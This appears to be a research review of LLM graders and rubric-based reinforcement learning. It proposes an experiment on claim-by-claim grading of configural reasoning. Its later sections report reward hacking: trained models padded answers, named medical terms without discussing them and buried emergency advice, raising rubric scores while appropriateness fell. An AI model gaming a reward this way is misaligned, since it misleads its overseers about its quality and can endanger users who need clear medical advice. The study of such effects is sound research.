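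| Benchmark | Direct scores | Explanation first | Weighted aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading cases | 70.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| ELI5 | 55.0% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| MT-Bench | 74.4% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| FairEval | 42.4% | 54.5% | 59.1% |

On FairEval, the rise from 42.4% to 59.1% is a relative gain of 39%. Most of it came from letting the model reason before scoring. The remaining 4.6 points amount to at most four of FairEval's 80 questions.

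Li and colleagues tested four models on the four benchmarks. With ties excluded, weighted aspects beat the better of the two simpler methods in 11 of the 16 comparisons, matched it in three and did worse in two. The average gain was about 1.3 points. Comparing against the better method each time is a demanding test. Even so, the benefit of splitting looks modest when the alternative is a holistic grader that also reasons before grading.

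Li and colleagues also had each model combine its own aspect scores into an overall score without the calculator. Agreement with people fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. They attribute this to the models' poor arithmetic, which is plausible for models from 2023. If the models did consider how the aspects of an answer interact, the benefit was too small to offset those errors.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) found the opposite problem with adding up scores. It used a small model to pick the best answer from several attempts at a question. Compared with taking the most common answer, the same judge's scores lowered accuracy by 10 points under one rule and raised it by 6.7 under another. The second rule kept the most common answer unless a rival met a fixed condition about the evidence. It kept that answer for 22 of 30 questions, and none of the eight changes replaced a right answer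 with a wrong one. However, the 6.7-point gain is only two more correct answers. The paper concludes that splitting the evaluation failed when the parts were added into a single score and worked when they were used to sort the candidates into groups.

### When a checklist helps

A checklist can also inform an overall verdict. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write yes-or-no questions for each task in six ways. Eight models then judged answers with and without these checklists. When given a checklist, a model answered every item and then gave its own overall verdict, which did not have to equal the sum of the items.

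Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that checklists help mainly when a model is unsure. They had each model judge every case ten times without a checklist, and used a checklist only if the verdicts varied. They tested this approach with 48 combinations of model and checklist type. It brought a statistically significant improvement for 20 of the combinations on 885 pairs of answers, but for none on 250 single answers that models rated from 1 to 5. No type of checklist was consistently best. On the pairs, six of the eight models did worst without a checklist.

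In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, written for the think tank RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest considering item-by-item grading for smaller models or long lists of criteria, but comparing its performance with that of a single rubric.

Furuhashi and colleagues then looked at why some checklists reduced agreement with people. They removed items one at a time and found that about 40% of them lowered agreement, usually slightly. Yet when they read a sample of these harmful items, they judged more than 85% to be reasonable, and most of the reasonable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks.

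Furuhashi and colleagues see this as a sign that the human ratings were inconsistent, and the experts who rated the single answers did agree only moderately with one another. Another explanation is that each item was valid but the raters cared about how the qualities combined. For example, a rater might value detail in an accurate answer but dislike it in an inaccurate one. An item that rewards detail would then help with some answers and hurt with others. They did not test for this. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by collecting more ratings of each answer, because averaging would remove random disagreement but not a shared preference for certain combinations.

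### Why the penalty remains unmeasured

None of these studies measures whether graders penalize sound configural reasoning. To do that, researchers would need answers that deserve a high score because they combine their evidence well. They would then test whether a grader scores these answers too low compared with answers that state the same facts but miss the connection.

MontageLie comes closest in form, because its true and rearranged summaries share the same events. But the true summaries mostly report what happened, and FActScore gave both kinds high marks, so it overrated the rearranged summaries rather than underrating the true ones. When a developer picks the best of several answers, underrating good answers and overrating bad ones may have much the same effect, since the good answer gets no advantage either way. The difference could matter more in training, because losing points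 for a sound inference discourages it more than gaining nothing does.

Some of the legal answers in the DeCE study must include sound reasoning of this kind, but no one marked which answers do. The preference benchmarks mix many types of requests, so an average over all of them could hide a large error on a few, as it did for Brown and Solomon's auditors.

All of these comparisons also score graders by how well they match labels, and the choice of labels can determine which grader ranks higher. Changing nine labels reversed Zhang's ranking, and changing how the experts gave their scores reversed the ranking in Yu and colleagues' study. A comparison on configural reasoning would need labels from people who judged whether the inference itself was sound. Experts who score an answer criterion by criterion might overlook a good connection for the same reason a claim-by-claim grader would.

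Many of the graders that split answers or judgments still received the whole answer or all of its claims at once. Zhang's answer-splitting grader read the entire answer, then listed the claims and gave its verdict in a single response. DeCE's precision check receives all the extracted claims together, and the models that scored aspects or filled in checklists were given the full answers. Such a grader can detect a conflict between two claims even if its instructions don't mention conflicts. FActScore and the sentence-level graders in MontageLie can't, so the small differences between splitting and holistic grading in the other studies give little reassurance about graders that check each claim alone. A direct test would have to keep the facts the same, change only the connection between them, and run both kinds of grader on the result.

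## An experiment that would isolate the bias

This proposed experiment would measure how much credit sound configural reasoning loses when a model grades it claim by claim. It would compare a claim-by-claim grader with a holistic one on arguments that depend on a combination of facts, and then on closely matched arguments that don't. No published study seems to have run the whole experiment.

### Cases with certain answers

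The researchers invent a setting and write a short manual for it, so that the right answer is certain and the grader can't rely on what it remembers from training. Suppose the setting is a factory that repairs pumps. In the additive cases, a worn seal takes 3 hours to repair, a cracked fan takes 4 and a bent shaft takes 5. If $s$, $f$ and $b$ equal 1 when the pump has that fault and 0 otherwise, the repair time in hours is

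$$3s+4f+5b.$$

In the configural cases, a worn seal and a cracked fan together flood the motor, which adds 5 hours:

$$3s+4f+5sf.$$

The answer should be a quantity rather than a decision, because a cutoff alone can create an interaction. If the factory scrapped any pump that needed 7 hours of work, then even under the first rule it would scrap a pump with both a worn seal and a cracked fan, but not a pump with only one of those faults.

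The next two arguments are both sound. The first is additive and the second configural.

> A worn seal takes 3 hours to repair. A cracked fan takes 4. A bent shaft adds another 5. This pump has all three, so the repair will take 12 hours.

> A worn seal takes 3 hours to repair. A cracked fan takes 4. Having both faults adds another 5. This pump has both, so the repair will take 12 hours.

The two arguments have the same length, arithmetic and conclusion, and each makes five true claims. A splitter might still list the faults one by one, giving three in the first argument and two in the second, so the researchers should also match the lists that the splitter produces.

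The same model grades every argument in two ways. Every request includes the manual and the pump's inspection record. As a claim-by-claim grader, the model checks each claim in a separate request and averages the verdicts. As a holistic grader, it gives one score from 0 to 1 for how well the argument supports its conclusion.

### A difference of differences

Let $A$ be the average claim-by-claim score and $H$ the average holistic score. The bias is

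$$B=(A_{\text{configural}}-H_{\text{configural}})-(A_{\text{additive}}-H_{\text{additive}}).$$

The scores in this table are invented.

| Grader | Additive arguments | Configural arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Holistic | 0.78 | 0.74 |

With these scores,

$$B=(0.62-0.74)-(0.80-0.78)=-0.14.$$

The holistic grader scores configural arguments 0.04 lower than additive ones, and the claim-by-claim grader scores them 0.18 lower. The difference of 0.14 is the extra penalty from grading claim by claim.

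The gap of 0.12 on configural arguments wouldn't by itself show bias, because one prompt may be stricter than the other. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that more detailed prompts alone made model judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points on a classification task. If a strict prompt lowered every claim-by-claim score by 0.10, the gap on configural arguments would grow to 0.22, but $B$ would still be −0.14.

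The subtraction removes only errors that affect both kinds of argument equally. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes a similar point about product tests in which a model judges two versions of a system. If the judge is more accurate on one version than on the other, adding more tasks does not remove the distortion.

The scoring scale can also mislead, because changing it can remove some interactions. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) notes that a change of scale cannot remove interactions in which an effect reverses direction. The effect does reverse in the invented scores, where the claim-by-claim grader gives higher scores than the other grader to additive arguments and lower scores to configural ones. A result without a reversal would be weaker evidence.

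Rounding can also create interactions. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested its detection method on 150 artificial datasets built without interactions. The method found almost none in the unrounded data, but when the answers were rounded to a questionnaire scale, it falsely detected interactions in 20% of the datasets. Both graders should therefore use the same fine scale. The experimenters should also run the whole analysis on simulated scores with no bias, to see how often it reports one.

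### How many cases

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect an average difference $\delta$ between two sets of scores on the same items. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in the difference on each item, the formula is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.4$ and $\delta=0.14$, this gives 64 items. But $B$ is the difference between two such averages, one for each kind of argument, so its variance is twice as large. The experiment therefore needs about 128 items of each kind, or 256 in all. Detecting a bias half as large would take four times as many items.

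The value of 0.4 is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since the grader disagreements Zhang reports for ASQA imply standard deviations of roughly 0.27 to 0.41, depending on the model.

These numbers also depend on the items being independent. If all 256 cases were about pumps, or if several arguments shared a case, the formula would understate the uncertainty. Miller found that accounting for this kind of clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. The researchers would need many settings besides pump repair, and should treat each setting as a cluster. They could also grade each argument several times and average the scores to remove some of the model's randomness.

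### Stated, implicit and missing reasons

The two pump arguments belong to the first arm of the experiment, in which the text states the interaction. A second arm leaves it implicit:

> This pump is ten years old. It has a worn seal and a cracked fan, so the repair will take 12 hours.

The reader has to work out from the manual where the extra 5 hours come from. The additive version mentions the bent shaft but not how long it takes to repair, so it leaves out 5 hours as well. If graders are only penalizing gaps in an argument, both versions should lose about the same number of points.

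In the third arm, the whole text is "The repair will take 12 hours." There is no reasoning to split, so both graders check the same sentence. If $B$ is still clearly negative, the claim-checking prompt probably works worse on configural cases in general, and the treatment of written reasoning isn't the cause.

Stating a fact outright can greatly change how a model uses it. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, asked models about scenes in pictures and then about the same scenes after a described change. One model identified the starting arrangement correctly in 100 of 160 sequences, but got the arrangement after the change wrong in 50 of those. When the prompt stated the starting arrangement, the model got all 50 right. Supplying the same information as an irrelevant entry didn't have this effect on the tasks where they tried it. The pump experiment could use a similar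 control, a sentence that mentions both faults without connecting them to the repair time.

### Flawed arguments made of true claims

Sound arguments can show only whether a grader is too harsh. To measure leniency, the researchers rearrange the implicit argument:

> This pump has a worn seal and a cracked fan. It is ten years old, so the repair will take 12 hours.

The manual states that age makes no difference to repair time, so the reasoning is wrong even though each separate claim is true. The two versions have the same length and nearly the same words. If the splitter drops the "so", the claim-by-claim grader can't distinguish them. A score of 0.62 for both would be 0.38 too low for the sound version and 0.62 too high for the flawed one.

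The researchers would make the same change to the additive arguments, attributing the full 12 hours to age there too. If the claim-by-claim grader gives both kinds of argument the same undeserved credit, it is missing bad reasons in general, not just in configural reasoning. The difference of differences, calculated on the flawed arguments alone, would show whether configural ones get extra credit.

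*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system for mathematical research, suggests subtler flaws. It warns that a proof can fail even when each section looks plausible, because a later step uses an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, a definition changes, or a case is missing. People should check any such argument before using it in the experiment, as Zheng and colleagues did with their rearranged summaries.

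With three sound arguments and one flawed argument for each of the 256 cases, each grader would score 1,024 arguments.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the value of $B$ that each explanation predicts for the sound arguments.

| Explanation | Interaction stated | Interaction implicit | Bare verdict | What should remove the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, equal for both kinds | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Nothing to remove |
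| Splitting breaks up the relation | Negative | Near zero | Near zero | Handwritten claims that keep the relation whole |
| Checking claims alone hides the relation | Near zero | Negative | Near zero | Showing the checker the whole argument |
| The claim-checking prompt copes worse with configural cases | Negative | Negative | Negative | A better prompt |

The first arm also tests the objection that a relation can be a claim like any other. If the splitter keeps "Having both faults adds another 5" as one claim, the checker can find it in the manual and the bias should disappear.

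Faults in the combining stage show up in the separate verdicts. If the splitter turns the flawed argument into four claims and the checker rejects only the claim about the reason for the 12 hours, the average score is still 0.75.

$B$ could also be positive. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that one overall verdict dilutes each criterion, because differences in style or coherence can cancel or outweigh a difference in the quality that matters. If that is right, the holistic grader's verdict might hardly depend on whether an argument gives the right reason, and a claim-by-claim grader that kept the "so" would do better.

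A holistic grader could also score sound arguments highly just because a correct conclusion makes the whole argument look good. It would then score the flawed versions almost as highly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) relies mainly on judging one criterion at a time to avoid this kind of halo effect. It also tests a mode in which the judge reads the whole rubric at once but still gives a verdict on each criterion. The same idea would work here with a third grader that reads the whole argument before judging each claim. This would separate the effect of splitting an argument into claims from the effect of judging each claim in isolation.

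When the holistic grader makes a mistake, the researchers can ask the model in a new conversation whether the two faults interact. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) used this technique on fact-checking models that ruled for one side although the evidence was mixed. When asked separately, two of the models recognized the conflict in about two thirds of these cases, so they had the information needed for the right verdict in those cases but didn't use it.

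### Studies that have run part of the design

Dixit and Hosseini (2026) ran the nearest existing experiment in *Are We Grading Properly?*. They took medical rubrics with criteria such as "all of the following" or "at least one of the following", split each criterion into equally weighted parts, and had the same model grade the same answers again. Both kinds of criterion contain an interaction. For two parts, "all of" is $x_1x_2$ and "at least one of" is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$.

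Splitting criteria raised some scores and lowered others, as Dixit and Hosseini had predicted. On the affected conversations in one benchmark, splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points, because partial answers earned credit. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points. If the grader had only become stricter or more lenient, both sets of scores would have moved in the same direction.

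Splitting an interaction into separate criteria can therefore make a score too generous or too harsh, depending on the interaction. If any one of three treatments would do, an answer that recommends one is complete, but the split rubric gives it a third of the points. The errors didn't change the ranking of the six models that Dixit and Hosseini compared, but they had no clinicians' judgments to show which scores were right. Their criteria also mostly list what an answer should contain, so the study doesn't test whether graders recognize sound inferences.

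Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) covered another part of this experiment in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They compared overall and criterion-by-criterion scores from people and models, on essays and on answers to instructions. But they measured agreement with human scores and did not separate items that depend on combinations from items that don't.

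### Labels, style and realism

Agreement with people would be a poor measure here because people may also average the parts. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied summaries that annotators were supposed to reject if even one sentence was unsupported. On two of four benchmarks, the annotators' verdicts matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the strict rule, whichever of five models judged the sentences. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

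The known rule determines the repair time, but the researchers still have to decide whether an argument with an unstated step deserves full marks. They should set that standard in advance and give it to both graders, because Zhang's ranking of graders reversed when the standard for a complete answer changed.

Style could confound the comparison because it can affect the holistic grader's scores but mostly not the claim checker's. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including a preference based on length, and found that even strong models had several. If configural arguments sounded more sophisticated, the holistic grader might score them higher for that reason, which would make the claim checker look biased.

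Matching arguments on only one feature can introduce a new bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) examined a benchmark that tried to remove length bias by making each preferred answer no longer than its rival. As a result, choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. Researchers running this experiment should check that a simple program can't identify the sound arguments from length and wording alone.

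The most serious limitation is that experts rarely have a manual that lists every interaction. Graders might still undervalue a doctor's unusual inference that no textbook covers even if $B$ were zero on the pumps, and if $B$ were negative, we still wouldn't know the size of the penalty in real medicine.

Realistic cases would help, but their labels would be less certain. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that human markers were themselves unreliable where marks depended on a holistic judgment. A follow-up could choose medical questions using the scale in *CasePlay* (2026), which rates from 1 to 5 how much a question depends on several clues together. At the top level, the answer becomes unstable if any major clue is missing. Doctors could confirm this by answering each question with and without a clue, and researchers would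 keep only the questions on which the doctors agreed both times.

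## Training models on summed rubric criteria

A model learns to produce whatever earns reward, so a grading error that affects only a few answers before training can affect most of its answers afterward.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, works best when a program can check the result, such as a math answer or code. No program can check medical advice that way, so developers increasingly use rubrics. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, and an LLM judge marks each one against a list of criteria. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

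The usual formula is a weighted sum:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its weight, which is negative for a fault. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) called this method explicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the answer with the full list of criteria and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation produced better models overall, and they noted that fixed weights can be brittle.

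### Why a model collects the cheap criteria

A weighted sum lets criteria compensate for one another. If the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$ and all the weights are positive, its expected reward is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Raising any $p_i$ therefore pays at a fixed rate, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer contains.

Suppose a rubric for the injured cyclist gives 10 points for sending him for a scan and 5 points each for advising rest, explaining concussion, listing warning signs and suggesting a follow-up visit. A model recommends the scan 30% of the time and includes each of the other items 40% of the time. Learning to recommend the scan every time would add 7 points on average, while learning to include the other four items every time would add 12. The model can add those four just by writing a longer answer, but it has to understand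 the case to recommend the scan. An answer with all four and no scan scores 67%, and one with only the scan scores 33%.

A model that could meet every criterion would still get the highest total score by doing so. The problem arises because training is limited and some criteria are much easier to learn than others. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in real training.

### Higher coverage and worse answers

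*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria. The researchers then tested it on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, the figure published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept those criteria out of training.

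Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The same happened with a model twice the size, whose appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers retrained the smaller model, testing it along the way, and found that most of the drop in appropriateness occurred within the first 50 of 300 steps.

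One test question was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion requires that a referral to emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. That answer would pass a criterion that required only a mention of emergency care, because its fault is in how the advice relates to the rest of the answer.

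A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures, and no clinicians graded the trained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians' labels on HealthBench was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Three judge models all found a drop in appropriateness, but its size varied widely. It was 28 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 according to GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8 according to a model from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared pairs of medical answers without seeing a rubric, and they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94%, respectively, of the pairs they could decide.

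### Reading the incentive before training

Before any training, the researchers also checked what would increase the reward. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. The last two columns show two other rewards built from the same rubrics. One gives credit for a group of criteria only when an answer meets all of them, and the other is ProRubric, the researchers' own method.

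| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score substantially, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by no more than the noise from rewording. An answer could therefore lose its key advice, gain a medical term and score higher than before.

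Grouping the criteria removed the credit for names but didn't create a large penalty for deleting the key advice. This is probably because the untrained model already failed many of the groups, and deleting advice can't lower the score of a group that already earns no credit.

### Length, drift and weights

To test whether long answers were the problem, the researchers halved the maximum length during training. Answers became 42% shorter, but their appropriateness barely changed.

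They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word choices drift from the original model's. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness but limited the gain in coverage to less than two points. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from duplicates and formatting didn't help either.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
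|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

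The training questions did not cause the problem. When the researchers trained the model to imitate released answers from the same dataset, each the highest-scoring of six attempts under the rubric, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Choosing good answers by their rubric scores was evidently much safer than letting a model search for whatever raises the score. However, imitation training lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice medical exam from 65% to 60%.

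Other researchers have tried to improve the sum itself. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence when the judge gives graded scores. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score by 0.8 on average and meeting another raises it by 0.4, the first has twice the influence. But equalizing the criteria's influence made the rankings less accurate. In one test, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70%.

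In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, much as exam designers treat answers to test questions. They report a gain of 1.7 points over standard training. Their method assumes that meeting a criterion always points toward higher quality, which is not true in the rubric for the two blood thinners.

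### The same criteria, combined differently

Changing how the criteria were combined did help. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria but sorted them into groups, and told the judge to pass a group only if every criterion in it was met. Appropriateness was then 34.9, which recovers about a third of the 28 points lost under the weighted sum. When the judge instead read the whole list and gave one overall score, appropriateness was 36.7, a recovery of nearly 40%. Coverage was also slightly higher than under the weighted sum in both cases.

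These results indicate that part of the fault lies in how the scores are combined. Even under the weighted sum, the judge read the entire answer and all the criteria in one request, so the difference can't come from splitting the answer or checking claims in isolation. However, the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the judge gave its verdict on each group directly, so its task changed along with the formula.

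ProRubric adds two things to grouping. An LLM sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of handling a case, such as ruling out emergencies, and rewrites each group as a short description. It also ends each description with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. Leaving the failure clauses aside, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},$$

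where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight ignoring signs, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The product is the interaction that the additive model lacks.

Multiplying the scores in a group changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has three easy criteria, each met 90% of the time, and a decisive one met 30% of the time, all independently. Improving an easy criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the other three are met, which is $0.9\times0.9\times0.3=0.24$. For the decisive criterion, that chance is $0.9^3=0.73$, so the same improvement raises the expected reward three times as much. Under a sum with equal weights, both improvements would raise it by the same amount.

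Failure clauses cover faults that no criterion mentions. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric had 32 criteria. ProRubric turned them into four groups, for recognizing an emergency, explaining the possible causes, describing the likely tests and communicating clearly. The emergency group fails if the answer makes the situation sound non-urgent.

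Because the method still adds up the groups, points from some groups can compensate for failure in another. In that example, the emergency group is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the reward.

ProRubric raised coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8, beating the weighted sum on both measures. However, its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers were still more than three times as long.

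The evidence for ProRubric's particular design is weaker than the evidence against summing single criteria. The overall score on the unaltered list did as well as ProRubric, as did giving partial credit for each group (36.3) and putting every criterion into one group (36.9). Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness to 34.5, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore does not claim that an all-or-nothing rule is best. None of the more successful rewards scores every criterion separately and adds up the results.

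### Why some subjects suffer more

The researchers repeated the training in science, general dialogue and writing. To compare the four subjects, they scored answers on four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and includes only helpful material. The next table shows how much that score changed after training on a weighted sum, and how much the reward rose when the researchers added something to the untrained model's answers.

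| Subject | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested but correct material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In medicine, a model could raise its reward both by naming terms and by adding correct but unnecessary material. In science, naming a term raised the reward little, because a criterion might require the answer to derive a threshold energy from a conservation law. Adding correct material still raised it, so the science answers became more complete but less focused.

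The explanation doesn't fit writing, where extra material raised rubric scores almost as much as in medicine but appropriateness rose. The researchers don't resolve this discrepancy. The rubrics also differed, with about seven criteria for each science question and about thirty for each question in the other subjects, so four subjects aren't enough to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

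The remedies also worked differently in dialogue and science. In dialogue, scoring the original criteria as a whole recovered nearly as much as ProRubric. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while grouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2. The researchers suspect that long groups of demanding criteria overload the judge unless they are first rewritten as a coherent description.

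Whether the science answers got worse depends on which model judges them and how it scores them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs when it compared whole answers. When it scored criterion by criterion, it marked the trained model's answers down for redundancy and found them less appropriate than the untrained model's. GPT-5.6-luna, also comparing whole answers, preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it could decide. A reader who wants a full survey may reasonably prefer the longer answer. On a test of research questions that rewards breadth, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9.

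### The case for missing criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already observed, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that training can raise rubric scores while making answers worse. They proposed a different cause, that the rubrics leave out too many of the ways an answer can be bad. A rubric author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead, ramble or overstate its case.

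They trained another small model on medical questions and had three leading models judge its answers against those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The comparison without a rubric wasn't entirely neutral, since the instructions told judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors.

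About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the model met many more of the rewarding criteria and slightly fewer of the penalizing ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not change the rubrics and retrain the model.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers added one fixed criterion to every medical rubric, requiring that the answer deal with what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, this alone raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. With the same addition, appropriateness reached 43.1 under ProRubric and 44.1 under the single overall score. The researchers do not count the new criterion as part of their method,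 because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to measure success.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right. A missing criterion and a bad combining rule each account for roughly a third of the loss, and fixing both recovers about two thirds. Neither experiment directly tests configural reasoning, since the main fault was padding rather than a failure to see what several findings mean together. But the incentive would be similar if the decisive criterion required the model to connect two findings and the easy criteria only required it to mention them.

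Mahmoud and colleagues also examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion that all three stronger models rejected. In a third of them, the criterion required two things together and the judge passed an answer with only one. In another 17%, the answer made the main claim but left out the required reason, contrast or qualification. These errors affect any remedy based on grouping, because grouping relies on the judge to check that all the parts hold. A stronger judge made about one seventh as many errors, but the mix of errors was similar.

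### Essential criteria first

A gated reward deals with compensation more directly by withholding credit unless the answer meets the essential criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues use a gated reward for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). They label each criterion essential or additional, and the reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise, the answer earns the usual weighted sum.

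In the injured cyclist's case, making the scan essential would reduce the score of an answer with only the four extras from 67% to zero. Across 15 image benchmarks, models trained with the full method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models rewarded only for correct final answers. But the method also changes how the judge checks criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

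*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses credit that depends on a condition the answer hasn't met, such as credit for using evidence well when the evidence is wrong. On 500 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with a strict gate on such credit scored 54.6, compared with 56.7 for one trained on the plain sum. A model trained with a softer rule scored 62.9.

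The softer rule reduces dependent credit without removing it. Let $p$ be the judge's score for a criterion, $q$ the estimated chance that its prerequisite holds, and $\lambda$ the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. The adjusted score is

$$p\,\bigl(q+(1-q)\lambda\bigr).$$

Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence but 0.3 for the accuracy of that evidence. With $\lambda=0.2$, the value for a strong prerequisite, the adjusted score is $0.9\times(0.3+0.7\times0.2)=0.40$. A plain sum would count the full 0.9. A strict gate would count none of it, so if the judge was wrong about the accuracy, the answer would lose credit it had earned.

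A strict rule can also leave the model with little to learn from. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a set of answers that all receive the same reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into one group, this happened in about two thirds of the sets.

The two studies don't necessarily disagree about strict rules. HealthBench's ordinary score reflects coverage more than appropriateness, so the gated model might have given more focused answers that earned fewer points, though nobody measured this.

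### Criteria about how the parts connect

Common advice is to write rubrics with separate criteria. Gunjal and colleagues ask that a judge be able to assess each item in isolation. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) faults items that bundle several requirements without partial credit. Its example is a single 10-point item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging. Splitting that item makes sense, since those qualities can vary separately. Splitting a criterion such as "explains why the slow pulse matters given the high blood pressure" would do harm, because neither half deserves credit alone.

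Some newer rubrics explicitly assess whether the parts of an answer support one another. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a five-point scale for coherence, covering whether conclusions connect clearly to the evidence and intermediate judgments behind them. An answer scores 2 if a reader can't reliably reconstruct how it got from the evidence to its conclusions. A list of the cyclist's vital signs followed by "he needs a scan" would probably score poorly. The judge in *MetaRubric* (2026) gives separate scores for whether an answer covers a criterion, whether it does so correctly, and whether the answer and the evidence support it. It then scores the whole answer for coherence and for how well its claims are supported.

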